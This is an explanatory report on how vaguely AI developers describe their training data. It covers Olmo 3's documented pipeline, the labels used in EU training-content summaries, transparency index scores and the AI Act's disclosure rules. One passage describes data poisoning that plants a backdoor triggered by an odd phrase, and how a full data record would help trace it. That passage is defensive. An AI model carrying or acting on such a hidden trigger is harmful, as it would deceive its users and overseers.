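# Vague public descriptions of AI training data, and what they prevent outsiders from checking

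## What would a full record of a model's training data contain?

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as text for a chatbot, pictures for an image generator, or recordings for a speech system. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from trillions of words, most of them from the public web. The companies behind the best-known models describe this material in broad phrases such as "publicly available data" or "data from partners", and they rarely publish an exact inventory. Such phrases are little help to a researcher who wants to repeat the training, a novelist who wants to know whether her books were included, or a security team trying to find the source of a strange behaviour.

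An exact inventory, or dataset list, would name every dataset the developer used, along with its version, how the developer processed it, and a fingerprint of each part. This much detail is needed because data can change between collection and training.

### From web page to model

A training run is the whole computation that turns a body of data (a corpus) into a finished model. Few developers have described one from end to end. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, did so for its Olmo 3 language models, which it released in late 2025 together with the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for nearly every step, and the training data comes from much the same kinds of sources as in other open projects. Commercial runs may well differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

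Collection usually starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 whose software visits web pages and stores copies that anyone can download. Its archive is a series of dated snapshots, each from a separate crawl. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent snapshot, CC-MAIN-2026-34, which took two weeks to crawl and contains 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes (about 400 trillion bytes) before compression. About a third of its addresses, 0.7 billion, had not appeared in any earlier crawl. The monthly snapshots that Common Crawl announced between July 2025 and August 2026 range from 1.97 to 2.61 billion pages. Ai2 began with 104 snapshots, which ran to the end of 2024, so the total by now is probably around 120.

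"Common Crawl" on its own could therefore mean any one of these snapshots or all of them. The same long document may also be complete in one snapshot and truncated in another, because the crawler cut files off at one mebibyte (roughly a million bytes) until March 2025 and has cut them off at five mebibytes since then.

The record would next describe filtering. Ai2's 104 snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. Its engineers dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, then pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, a cut of almost 85%. They then removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents. The second deleted near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, leaving 9.8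 billion. The third removed passages that recur across many pages, such as menus and footers, leaving 9.7 billion.

Developers train on only some of the text that survives, and the proportions they choose for its different parts are called the data mixture. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many very small models on different proportions, and used the results to predict the best mixture. It then included the highest-quality pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. Another classifier graded the pages. It had been trained to recognize "good" text using several datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Anyone rebuilding the corpus would need that classifier too.

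Pretraining is the long stage in which the model works through the mixture and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. For Olmo 3, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and over 90% of the computing. Ai2 followed it with a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Based on Ettinger and colleagues' breakdown, about 57% of those tokens were synthetic, meaning another model wrote or rewrote them. Some are reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, whose training data Google has not released, so even a very complete dataset list can contain entries that originate partly in another developer's undisclosed data.

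A third stage of base training, on long documents, taught the model to handle long inputs. Post-training then taught it to answer questions. The post-training datasets consist of example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task and its attempt is scored. Across the industry, this material comes from paid writers, from conversations with a company's own users, and increasingly from other models. It is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, but it strongly shapes how the finished system behaves, so a full record has to include it.

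### How a hash identifies a file

With so many large files, a hash identifies the version someone used better than a name does. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file's contents. For a hash function to be approved by NIST, the US standards agency, it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. The most common choice is SHA-256, part of a family that NIST's *Hash Functions* traces to the federal standard FIPS 180-4. Its 256-bit output is written as 64 characters.

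Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, displays such a hash for a 198-megabyte file of training text. The hash is 64 characters long and begins 69e9deb1. Anyone with a file they believe is identical can compute its hash and compare the two, which will not match if even one comma differs.

Some researchers already publish hashes routinely. The repository for *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) includes SHA-256 hashes of the study's artificial corpora, so readers who run the generating scripts can check that their output matches. But a hash doesn't reveal a file's contents to someone who doesn't have the file, or show someone with a slightly different copy how similar the two are.

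### One entry, written out

The table below shows one entry from a dataset list, for the web portion of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, using figures from Ettinger and colleagues. The hash comes from the Hugging Face file just mentioned, which is not part of Olmo 3, and is included only to show the format. A real entry would include a hash for every file and a code version for every tool. The right column shows the kind of label that usually appears instead of such an entry.

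| Field | Full entry | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl web pages, with text extracted by the Resiliparse program | "publicly available web data" |
| Snapshot | 104 crawls up to 31 December 2024, each under its own identifier | none |
| Filter version | Ai2's blocklist and its length, symbol and repetition rules; English only, by the lid.176 classifier; three passes of duplicate removal; quality grading | none |
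| Document count | 3.15 billion, from a pool of 9.67 billion | none |
| Share of the mixture | 76.1% (4.51 of 5.93 trillion tokens) | none |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 69e9deb1fb4cce94cfc3a775f058cccfd8e4c2e836f8fdeb7a6e903d922f51df | none |

The pool and the mixture need separate records because their contents differ. About two thirds of the web documents in Ai2's cleaned pool never reached the mixture, so a person who found her blog in the pool would not know whether the model was trained on it. Ai2 also repeated the pool's 137 billion tokens of code, which brought the total to 409 billion in training.

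Even a careful reader can mistake which version of a dataset a model was trained on. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the web page for the candidate data, lists a mixture labelled 6T-1025 as the data used for both sizes of Olmo 3. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page instead lists one labelled 5.5T-1125 for the larger model. The second label looks right for that model, since Ettinger and colleagues put its pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens, but a reader has to compare sources to work that out, even though Ai2 is about as open as developers come.

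Much of this record-keeping is clerical. Purdue University, which keeps a copy of the January 2026 crawl for its researchers, catalogues it by snapshot, format, size, number of files (100,000) and download date. Model developers seldom publish the equivalent. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 language model releases on 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining. A chatbot drafted the scores and both authors checked them. For 27 of the releases, the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) but little of what went into making it. The developer stated the size of the data for 23 of these releases. One met the criterion for disclosing public datasets, and none included a breakdown by subject area or enough information to replicate the data. The other 14 releases came with the data or the means to rebuild it. All 14 met the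 replication criterion, but only three included an adequate breakdown by subject.

Datasheets and data cards are standard forms in which the maker of a dataset records its source, its contents and what it is fit for. Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Data Transparency*, point out that such forms describe a particular dataset and mainly serve people who are deciding whether to build with it. Showing which datasets a given model used requires documentation of the model. Yacine Jernite, in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), doubts how much any single document can convey about a corpus of millions or trillions of items. He notes that the makers of the Pile, an early open corpus, had more success by filling in a datasheet for each major component.

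### Repeating, auditing, tracing

How complete a record has to be depends on what someone wants to do with it.

The most demanding use of the record is repeating a training run closely enough to get the same model, or one that behaves the same in the respects tested. This requires every field in the table for every dataset at every stage. It also requires information that a dataset list doesn't include, namely the training code, the settings, the order of the data and the number of passes over it. For example, according to the breakdown in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the two smallest models in Ai2's previous generation, OLMo 2, were trained on one pass over the pretraining mixture (4 trillion tokens), while the largest was trained on one and a half passes (6 trillion), a difference that a dataset list alone would not show.

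Even a full record may not be enough to reproduce a model exactly. Anyone can retrain the small models studied in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) from a public corpus with the recorded settings in under a day on one graphics processor, but the results still differ at the bit level between devices. Ai2 also describes its released mixtures as reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. For most scientific purposes, a model that behaves similarly is probably good enough.

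A data audit is a check, by someone other than the developer, of what a model was or was not trained on. It requires less detail about the computation and more about the contents of the training data. The order of the data and the training settings hardly matter. An auditor can show that a model was trained on a certain corpus from a single entry in the record, but showing that it was not requires the whole list, including post-training and synthetic data, and some reason to believe that nothing is missing.

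Sometimes a record would only need to give each dataset's name and version. Worth and colleagues recall the 2023 discovery that LAION-5B, a public image dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contained over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. Investigators at Stanford then tried to find out which other models had used LAION-5B, but poor documentation made this hard to determine.

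Other audits require access to the text itself or a search tool over it. Hashes can't reliably show whether one novel is in the corpus, because they catch only byte-for-byte copies, and text extraction and duplicate removal will usually have altered the bytes. Jernite describes a search tool for ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM model, that returns short snippets with sensitive details blacked out. To check whether the developer obtained the novel lawfully, an auditor would need a field that the table above lacks. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* sets out a minimum standard that is looser than a dataset list in most respects, asking for each dataset's size and purpose, but it also asks where the underlying material came from and under what conditions the developer got it. An auditor concerned with copyright or privacy would want the table to include that information.

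Tracing works backwards from something the model does to the data responsible. It requires searchable text, a record of the stage at which each document entered training, and preferably copies of the model saved during training, so that an investigator can see when the behaviour first appeared. Ettinger and colleagues give an example of the problems that arise without this information. Some experiments had found that reinforcement learning improved models' test scores about as much with spurious rewards as with correct ones. A possible explanation is that the midtraining data already contained the test questions, but this was hard to check because the leading experiments used models with undisclosed data. Ai2 built a variant of Olmo 3 for such studies and removed reinforcement-learning problems that overlapped with data from the earlier stages.

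A more urgent reason to trace training data is security. Data poisoning means putting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. With a full record, an investigator who had discovered a trigger could search the corpus for it, see which snapshot it arrived in and which filter failed to remove it, and look up the other models that used the same snapshot.

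Finding the phrase would not quite prove that those documents caused the behaviour, because a model can learn the same behaviour from several sources. The cleanest test is to retrain the model without those documents and see whether the behaviour disappears, so the investigator needs everything required to repeat the training run.

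## What do developers mean by "public", "licensed" and "partner" data?

Developers used to publish fuller records of their training data. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of large language models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) listed seven sources of training data and the share that each contributed. Filtered Common Crawl pages supplied 67%, a second web corpus called C4 supplied 15%, and GitHub code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each. The rest came from scientific papers (2.5%) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2%). The paper also gave each source's size on disk and the number of passes over it. A reader could see what nearly all of the material was and where to look for it. The record still wasn't a dataset list, because it had no hashes and didn't identify the five snapshots, from between 2017 and 2020, that the web pages came from.

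A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's pretraining data in one sentence, as "publicly available data (such as internet data) and data licensed from third-party providers". OpenAI said it was withholding details of the dataset, and much else, for competitive and safety reasons. When Meta released Llama 2 that July, it replaced the table with a similarly brief description, "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It added that the data totaled two trillion tokens and included none from Meta's own products.

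Later descriptions tended to add labels but little detail. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, reproduces OpenAI's description of the data for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025. OpenAI listed public information from the internet, information it accesses through partnerships with third parties, and information from users, human trainers and researchers.

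These labels describe how a developer obtained data or who allowed its use, but they don't identify the works in it. Similarly, a library could accurately describe its collection as bought, borrowed and donated books, but nobody could use that description alone to find out whether the library had a particular novel.

### What each label covers

"Publicly available" usually means that whoever collected the data could reach it without a password or a contract. That includes Wikipedia, free articles on a newspaper's website, a teenager's blog, the US patent archive, and a stolen customer database posted on a forum. Meta's description of LLaMA's training data applied the phrase to Books3, a collection of pirated books.

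The label also doesn't indicate when the data was public. If a blogger deleted her site in 2020, copies may well remain in older Common Crawl snapshots, and a developer who trains on those can still call the data public.

People often confuse "publicly available" with two narrower terms from copyright law. A work is in the public domain if nobody holds copyright in it, either because the copyright has expired, as with Jane Austen's novels, or because it never existed, as with most works of the US federal government. A work is openly licensed if the owner keeps the copyright but lets anyone reuse the work on stated conditions. For example, anyone may copy Wikipedia's text if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. Most web pages are probably neither, because their owners let people read them but have given no general permission to copy them. A work can also be in the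 public domain without being publicly available, such as a rare 18th-century pamphlet in a private collection.

A developer that describes its data as "publicly available" has not claimed to have anyone's permission to use it. Whether the developer needed permission depends on the country, and courts are still deciding many of the cases.

Even "we crawled the public web" omits details that can affect which sites end up in the data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and that outsiders don't know how these discover pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research it cites found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions.

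Open Future takes nearly the opposite view. It thinks the major developers all pretrain on roughly the same corpus, everything public that they can get, and that honest disclosures would list nearly identical websites. If that is right, "publicly available" is less ambiguous than it looks. But Open Future offers no measurements, and two companies that collect the same pages could still train on quite different ones if they filter as heavily as Ai2 does.

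"Licensed" data is material that a developer has permission to use from someone who has, or claims to have, the right to give it. The material could be a news agency's archive, a stock-photo library, medical textbooks or posts on a discussion forum. Permission to use forum posts typically comes from the company that runs the forum, so the people who wrote them may not know about the deal. Wan, Klyman and colleagues note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that outsiders know little about these contracts, including their total cost and what individual creators receive. Licences also differ in scope. One publisher may let a developer train on its articles, while another only lets a chatbot display extracts.

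"Partner" data is even vaguer, since a partnership need not involve a copyright licence or payment. A partner could be a hospital group that shares anonymised scans, a university library with digitised books, a broker that sells consumer profiles, or a ministry that supplies court transcripts. The label also doesn't show whether the partner created the data or got it from somebody else.

"User" data can include questions typed into a chatbot, ratings of its answers, coding sessions, and uploaded files. Some of this material may be someone else's work. If a student who has agreed to let their chats be used for training pastes in a chapter of a novel, the chapter can enter the training data as user data without the novelist's consent.

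"Synthetic" data could be arithmetic problems a model wrote from scratch, a chatbot's worked answers, a simplified Wikipedia article or a close paraphrase of a newspaper investigation. The label describes only the last step in making the data, not any material the developer gave the model to work from.

The same text can also enter training data under several labels. A newspaper article might be on the newspaper's website, in a licensed archive, in a user's chat and in a synthetic rewrite. An editor who knows that her newspaper never signed a licensing deal can rule out only the licensed archive.

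### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

EU law now requires developers to describe their training data on a standard form, with separate fields for sources such as public datasets, licensed data and crawling. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated 2 September 2026, covers its flagship model, which went on the EU market the next day. At seven pages, it is far longer than the sentence about GPT-4, but most of its fields contain the same kinds of label.

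OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for the amount of text, the highest of three bands. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens and one of 100 trillion would both fall in this band. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the band below, which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. OpenAI also ticked the top bands for other media: over a billion images, over a million hours of audio and over a million hours of video.

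OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which of its more than a hundred snapshots it used. It describes the other public datasets as broad collections of text and images from "public repositories, online platforms, and specialized websites", including "image-text datasets". LAION-5B, the dataset in which investigators found child abuse images, would fit this description, but so would thousands of harmless collections. Anyone repeating the Stanford team's search for models trained on LAION-5B couldn't tell from this field whether Astra was one of them.

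In the licensing field, a company states whether it has signed commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No". It explains that its broad partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content in its products, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. A reader can't tell from this whether any particular publisher's archive went into training or only into ChatGPT's search results. According to Orr, OpenAI's separate summary under a California law lists licensed third-party datasets among its sources, which makes the answer "Other" harder to understand.

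The next field covers private data from other third parties. OpenAI ticked "Yes" and wrote that the data spans "a diverse set of domains and contexts to improve GPT-6 Astra". It had used the same sentence for GPT-5.2, changing only the model's name.

OpenAI listed types of website in the field for the most relevant domain names, including technical repositories, government resources, "document-hosting and sharing services", general-interest sites and regional portals. Almost any large website fits one of these types. Domain names would have been far more useful, because site owners could have looked for their own.

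OpenAI was more specific about its crawler, giving its name, GPTBot, and a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026. It also links to a page listing the crawler's IP addresses and the identifier it sends to websites. With these, a site's owner can search the server's logs for visits from GPTBot. The owner still can't tell whether the pages ended up in the training data, because OpenAI may have filtered them out after a visit or got them through Common Crawl without one. But the visits are evidence that an outsider can check, which most of the fields don't provide.

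OpenAI was founded in late 2015 and introduced its GPTBot crawler in 2023. The oldest pages therefore presumably come from someone else's crawl, which OpenAI doesn't identify.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated five weeks earlier, gives a collection period from about 2018 to December 2025. Astra's period starts about five years earlier and ends five months later, yet the descriptions of the crawled content and of the most relevant sites are word for word the same for both models. The descriptions therefore don't show what the extra years contributed.

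OpenAI describes its filtering just as loosely. It writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, which would be true whether it used all of them or only one. It is more definite elsewhere, stating that it filtered Astra's data for sites known for persistent copyright infringement, using the US Trade Representative's published list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal". Readers can look up the listed markets, but they can't tell which of them OpenAI excluded.

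OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data, but it used specialised internal models and third-party models that it doesn't name. It lists ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as products whose users' data it may train on. It gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for "some data", so the date isn't strictly a cut-off for the whole corpus.

### How other developers word it

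Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (23 July 2026) uses the same EU form for Claude Opus 5. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral's Large 3, the table below uses the developers' short descriptions from late 2025, as Open Future quotes them. Each is a single passage in a longer technical document, so it had less room for detail.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
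|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl; others by kind | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | "Readily downloadable" datasets, none named | Public information from the internet |
| Crawling | GPTBot, 2013 to 2026 | ClaudeBot, 2024 to 2026 | Crawlers, none named | Not listed separately |
| Licensed data | "Other" | Yes, no licensor named | Yes, no licensor named | Yes, no licensor named |
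| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Chats and coding sessions, with consent or feedback; employees' use of internal models | Users of Google products and of the model | Le Chat and AI Studio |
| Synthetic data | Three models named, others not | Kinds of model only | Yes, no model named | Made internally, no model named |
| Other sources | Tasks written by staff, vendors and professionals | "Acquired physical texts" | Data from Google's business operations and workforce | None listed |

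No developer is the most open on every row. Anthropic gives a plain "Yes" on licensing where OpenAI does not, and it explains more fully how a user's conversation can end up in training. OpenAI is more precise about synthetic data. Google separates datasets that anyone can download from pages its crawlers collected, while Mistral's phrase "publicly-available information from the internet" does not make that distinction. But Google also includes a category for whatever it "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", which could be almost anything given its range of products.

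Some of the names are less informative than they seem. GitHub and Hugging Face host an enormous number of datasets, so naming them doesn't identify which datasets a developer used. In the field for domain names, Anthropic lists some kinds of sites and adds that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.

Developers may also report the same kind of material under different categories. OpenAI ticked the box for audio in its summary for Astra and explained that transcripts represent some of the recordings. Anthropic marked audio as "Not applicable" for Claude Opus 5, yet it lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data. It seems that recordings could have entered the corpus as transcripts, which would count as synthetic text. If so, a podcaster who read only the audio row would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had used no recordings.

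Anthropic's phrase "acquired physical texts" probably refers mainly to printed books, but it would also cover newspapers, theses, manuals or a company's paper archive. Anthropic doesn't say how it acquired the texts.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gave top marks to a Swiss group's summary for its Apertus model, so the form itself isn't what keeps the answers vague.

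### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have been measuring disclosures like these since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build large general-purpose models. Its third edition appeared in December 2025, and a 2026 edition doesn't seem to have come out. A Brazilian news report from 13 October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), still treats the third edition as current, and Orr was citing that edition on 29 October.

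Wan and colleagues wrote 100 indicators, each worth one point, and stated the standard for earning each point. They contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their flagship models. The team compiled reports on six more companies from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

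The mean score fell to 40.69 out of 100, from 58 the year before. (The paper's abstract gives it as 40, and the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41.) The drop is hard to interpret because the test changed. Fifty-five indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several indicators stricter. The team also added four companies, none of which scored above 32.

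Two findings are better signs that companies had become less forthcoming. The proportion of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and Wan and colleagues found that some had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Twelve of the index's indicators cover how a company acquired its training data, and companies earned 31% of those points on average. Another five cover properties of the data, such as its size, languages and subject areas. Companies averaged 15% on these, the lowest for any part of the index, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Google scored 33% on acquisition, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and Mistral zero, and all four scored zero on properties. These scores are for older models than the ones in the table above, and they predate the EU summaries.

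In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, Anthropic earned a point for stating its methods of acquiring data, such as crawling, licensing and generating it with models. It earned none for the five indicators about the largest sources within particular categories. Anthropic said this information is proprietary and that naming licensors would not necessarily make development more responsible. But outsiders can't check a licence without knowing who granted it, even if naming licensors wouldn't make Anthropic behave more carefully. About a year later, Anthropic named Common Crawl in its EU summary, probably because the law required an answer.

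IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to name its licensed sources. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* names OntoChem, whereas Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* has "Not disclosed" for the same item. IBM also earned every other point for training data, which shows that a large company can meet this standard. It may have risked less than its rivals by disclosing this information, because it sells mainly to businesses and doesn't train on its customers' data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, but they think the wide gap between companies is mostly a matter of choice.

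Orr doubts that more detail would be enough to hold developers to account. He argues that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why a developer included it or how anyone could contest the decision. This is a fair objection if the aim is to change a developer's choices. But an investigator tracing a backdoor, or an author looking for her novel, would have little use for the reasons without knowing the contents.

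The index also requires less detail than a dataset list would need. Its indicator for replicable data requires developers to list all training data that is public or obtainable from third parties and say where to get it, but not to give hashes or the order of training. In Stanford CRFM's example of an answer that would earn the point for public datasets, a developer names the Pile and Common Crawl as its only two sources and doesn't specify any snapshots.

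## Why do disclosure laws produce summaries and not dataset lists?

The EU's AI Act and a Californian law, Assembly Bill 2013, both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. A developer can comply with either without publishing a hash, a filter version or the proportions of its data mixture. The people who drafted the EU's form did not intend it to produce a dataset list, and neither OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4 nor its summary for GPT-6 Astra is one.

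### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, and free and open-source models aren't exempt.

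The legislators explained their aims in recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts and regulators read an EU law. They wanted to help copyright holders and others with "legitimate interests" enforce their rights, but also to protect trade secrets. They compromised on a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, a developer might list its main data collections and explain the rest in narrative form.

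The European Commission published its template for training data summaries in July 2025, after a consultation that drew over 430 responses. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), requiring details of specific works would have gone beyond the word "summary" in the Act. The Commission also chose not to require disclosure of the exact mix of sources, and it set different levels of detail for different kinds of data.

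| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each, and how it chose the parts it used | Share of the mixture |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description | Names |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | Licensors and works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are already publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
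| Crawled pages | Crawlers and their behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names | The other domain names, and individual pages |
| User data | Which products it came from, and in which media | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models that are on the market, and information about any others | The texts those models worked from |

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data in its medium, such as text or images. Developers measure this after filtering, and they are not allowed to split a dataset to get under the threshold.

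If the template had applied to Meta's original LLaMA model, Meta could have described the books in its training data in general terms and never named the pirated Books3 dataset. The training data came to about 4.7 terabytes, all from sources that Meta described as public, and books made up 85 gigabytes, or 1.8%. But books were 4.5% of the text used in training, because Meta trained on them more than twice. The threshold is based on size, and the datasets that create the most legal or safety risk may well be small.

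The rule on crawled pages also mainly reveals large sources. A developer has to rank the domain names it crawled by the amount of content taken from each, and list the top 10%. For a crawl of five million domains, that would be 500,000 names, so the Commission suggests publishing the list as a file. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A novelist's personal website probably wouldn't make either list. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted site, but it doesn't require them to.

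Even so, a list of half a million domains would be far more informative than what the large developers have published. OpenAI and Anthropic filled in this field with types of website. They may be relying on the Commission's notice, which refers to a summary "in a summarised narrative form". But the field calls for a list and gives "example.com" as the format, so describing types of site seems to fall short.

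The Commission justifies the lighter duty for licensed data by pointing out that the rightsholders are parties to the licences and so already know about them. This reasoning works well for a newspaper that signed its own deal. But the template also accepts collecting societies and content aggregators as representatives, and an author whose work was licensed through one of them may never have seen the contract.

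### What the AI Office receives, and what it checks

Developers must also keep fuller technical documentation, which European Commission guidance says they have to give the AI Office and national authorities on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation covers the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, the number of data points, and the methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias. It also covers the computing power and energy used in training. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

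The documentation required by Annex XI would give the AI Office much more information than the public gets, but it isn't a dataset list. It doesn't have to include an inventory of files, hashes or the order of training. An official who wanted to know whether a model was trained on LAION-5B, for example, might have to ask the developer.

In its notice, the European Commission says that the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but won't carry out a "work-by-work assessment" or check whether specific content was used in training. This follows recital 108 of the Act. An official can therefore spot an empty field fairly easily, but would probably miss a dataset that the developer left out of a form that looks complete.

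### How good are the published summaries?

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, built a scoring system for the summaries. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and the third at Mozilla. They broke the template into 242 questions. An evaluator gives each answer one point, half a point or none, then weights the score by the question's importance. Averaging the weighted scores gives one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

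In January 2026 the team looked for summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. It found five documents from other developers, although the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 wasn't labelled as a summary under the Act. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Where the template asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

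Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the running list in its *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. In August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the December list includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

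The Lab also judged that 46 models lacked a summary they needed. Fourteen are Google's. Four are IBM's, which is surprising given how openly IBM answered the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The figure of 46 is less certain than the count of published summaries, because it depends on which models need a summary of their own. The Commission allows one document to cover several models if its contents would be identical for each. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lab couldn't tell whether Luna's summary was meant to cover both. The Lab may also have missed some summaries, since developers put them in places that are hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act.

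Here are some of the Lab's grades from December:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
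| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Small companies and publicly funded groups that release their models openly hold the top places on the list, while the best-funded laboratories are in the lower half. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can produce a good summary without being overburdened, large companies can too.

The grades don't measure how far each developer complies with the law, though, because the evaluators counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more. A company can therefore lose marks for omitting something the Act lets it omit. The form is also easier for some developers. A group that trains only on public datasets can mark the sections on users, licences and crawlers as not applicable. Bria AI, which trained Bria 3.2 entirely on licensed data, earned high grades partly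 because the template requires so little about licences. A photographer can't tell from Bria's summary whether her pictures were in the data.

In the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic scored 18% for completeness on public datasets and 27% on private ones, but 100% for correctness on both. An outside evaluator can check that the answers fit the questions and don't contradict each other, but would need access to Anthropic's records to check that they are true.

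These caveats don't explain the whole gap. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although this is a mandatory field for any company that runs a crawler. It also found that most developers using Common Crawl hadn't identified the version.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows gaps in the summaries for these older models if developers can't recover the missing information without disproportionate effort and explain why. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

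The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which concerns the most advanced models, the European Commission says these "technical compliance dialogues" are its first choice and that it keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

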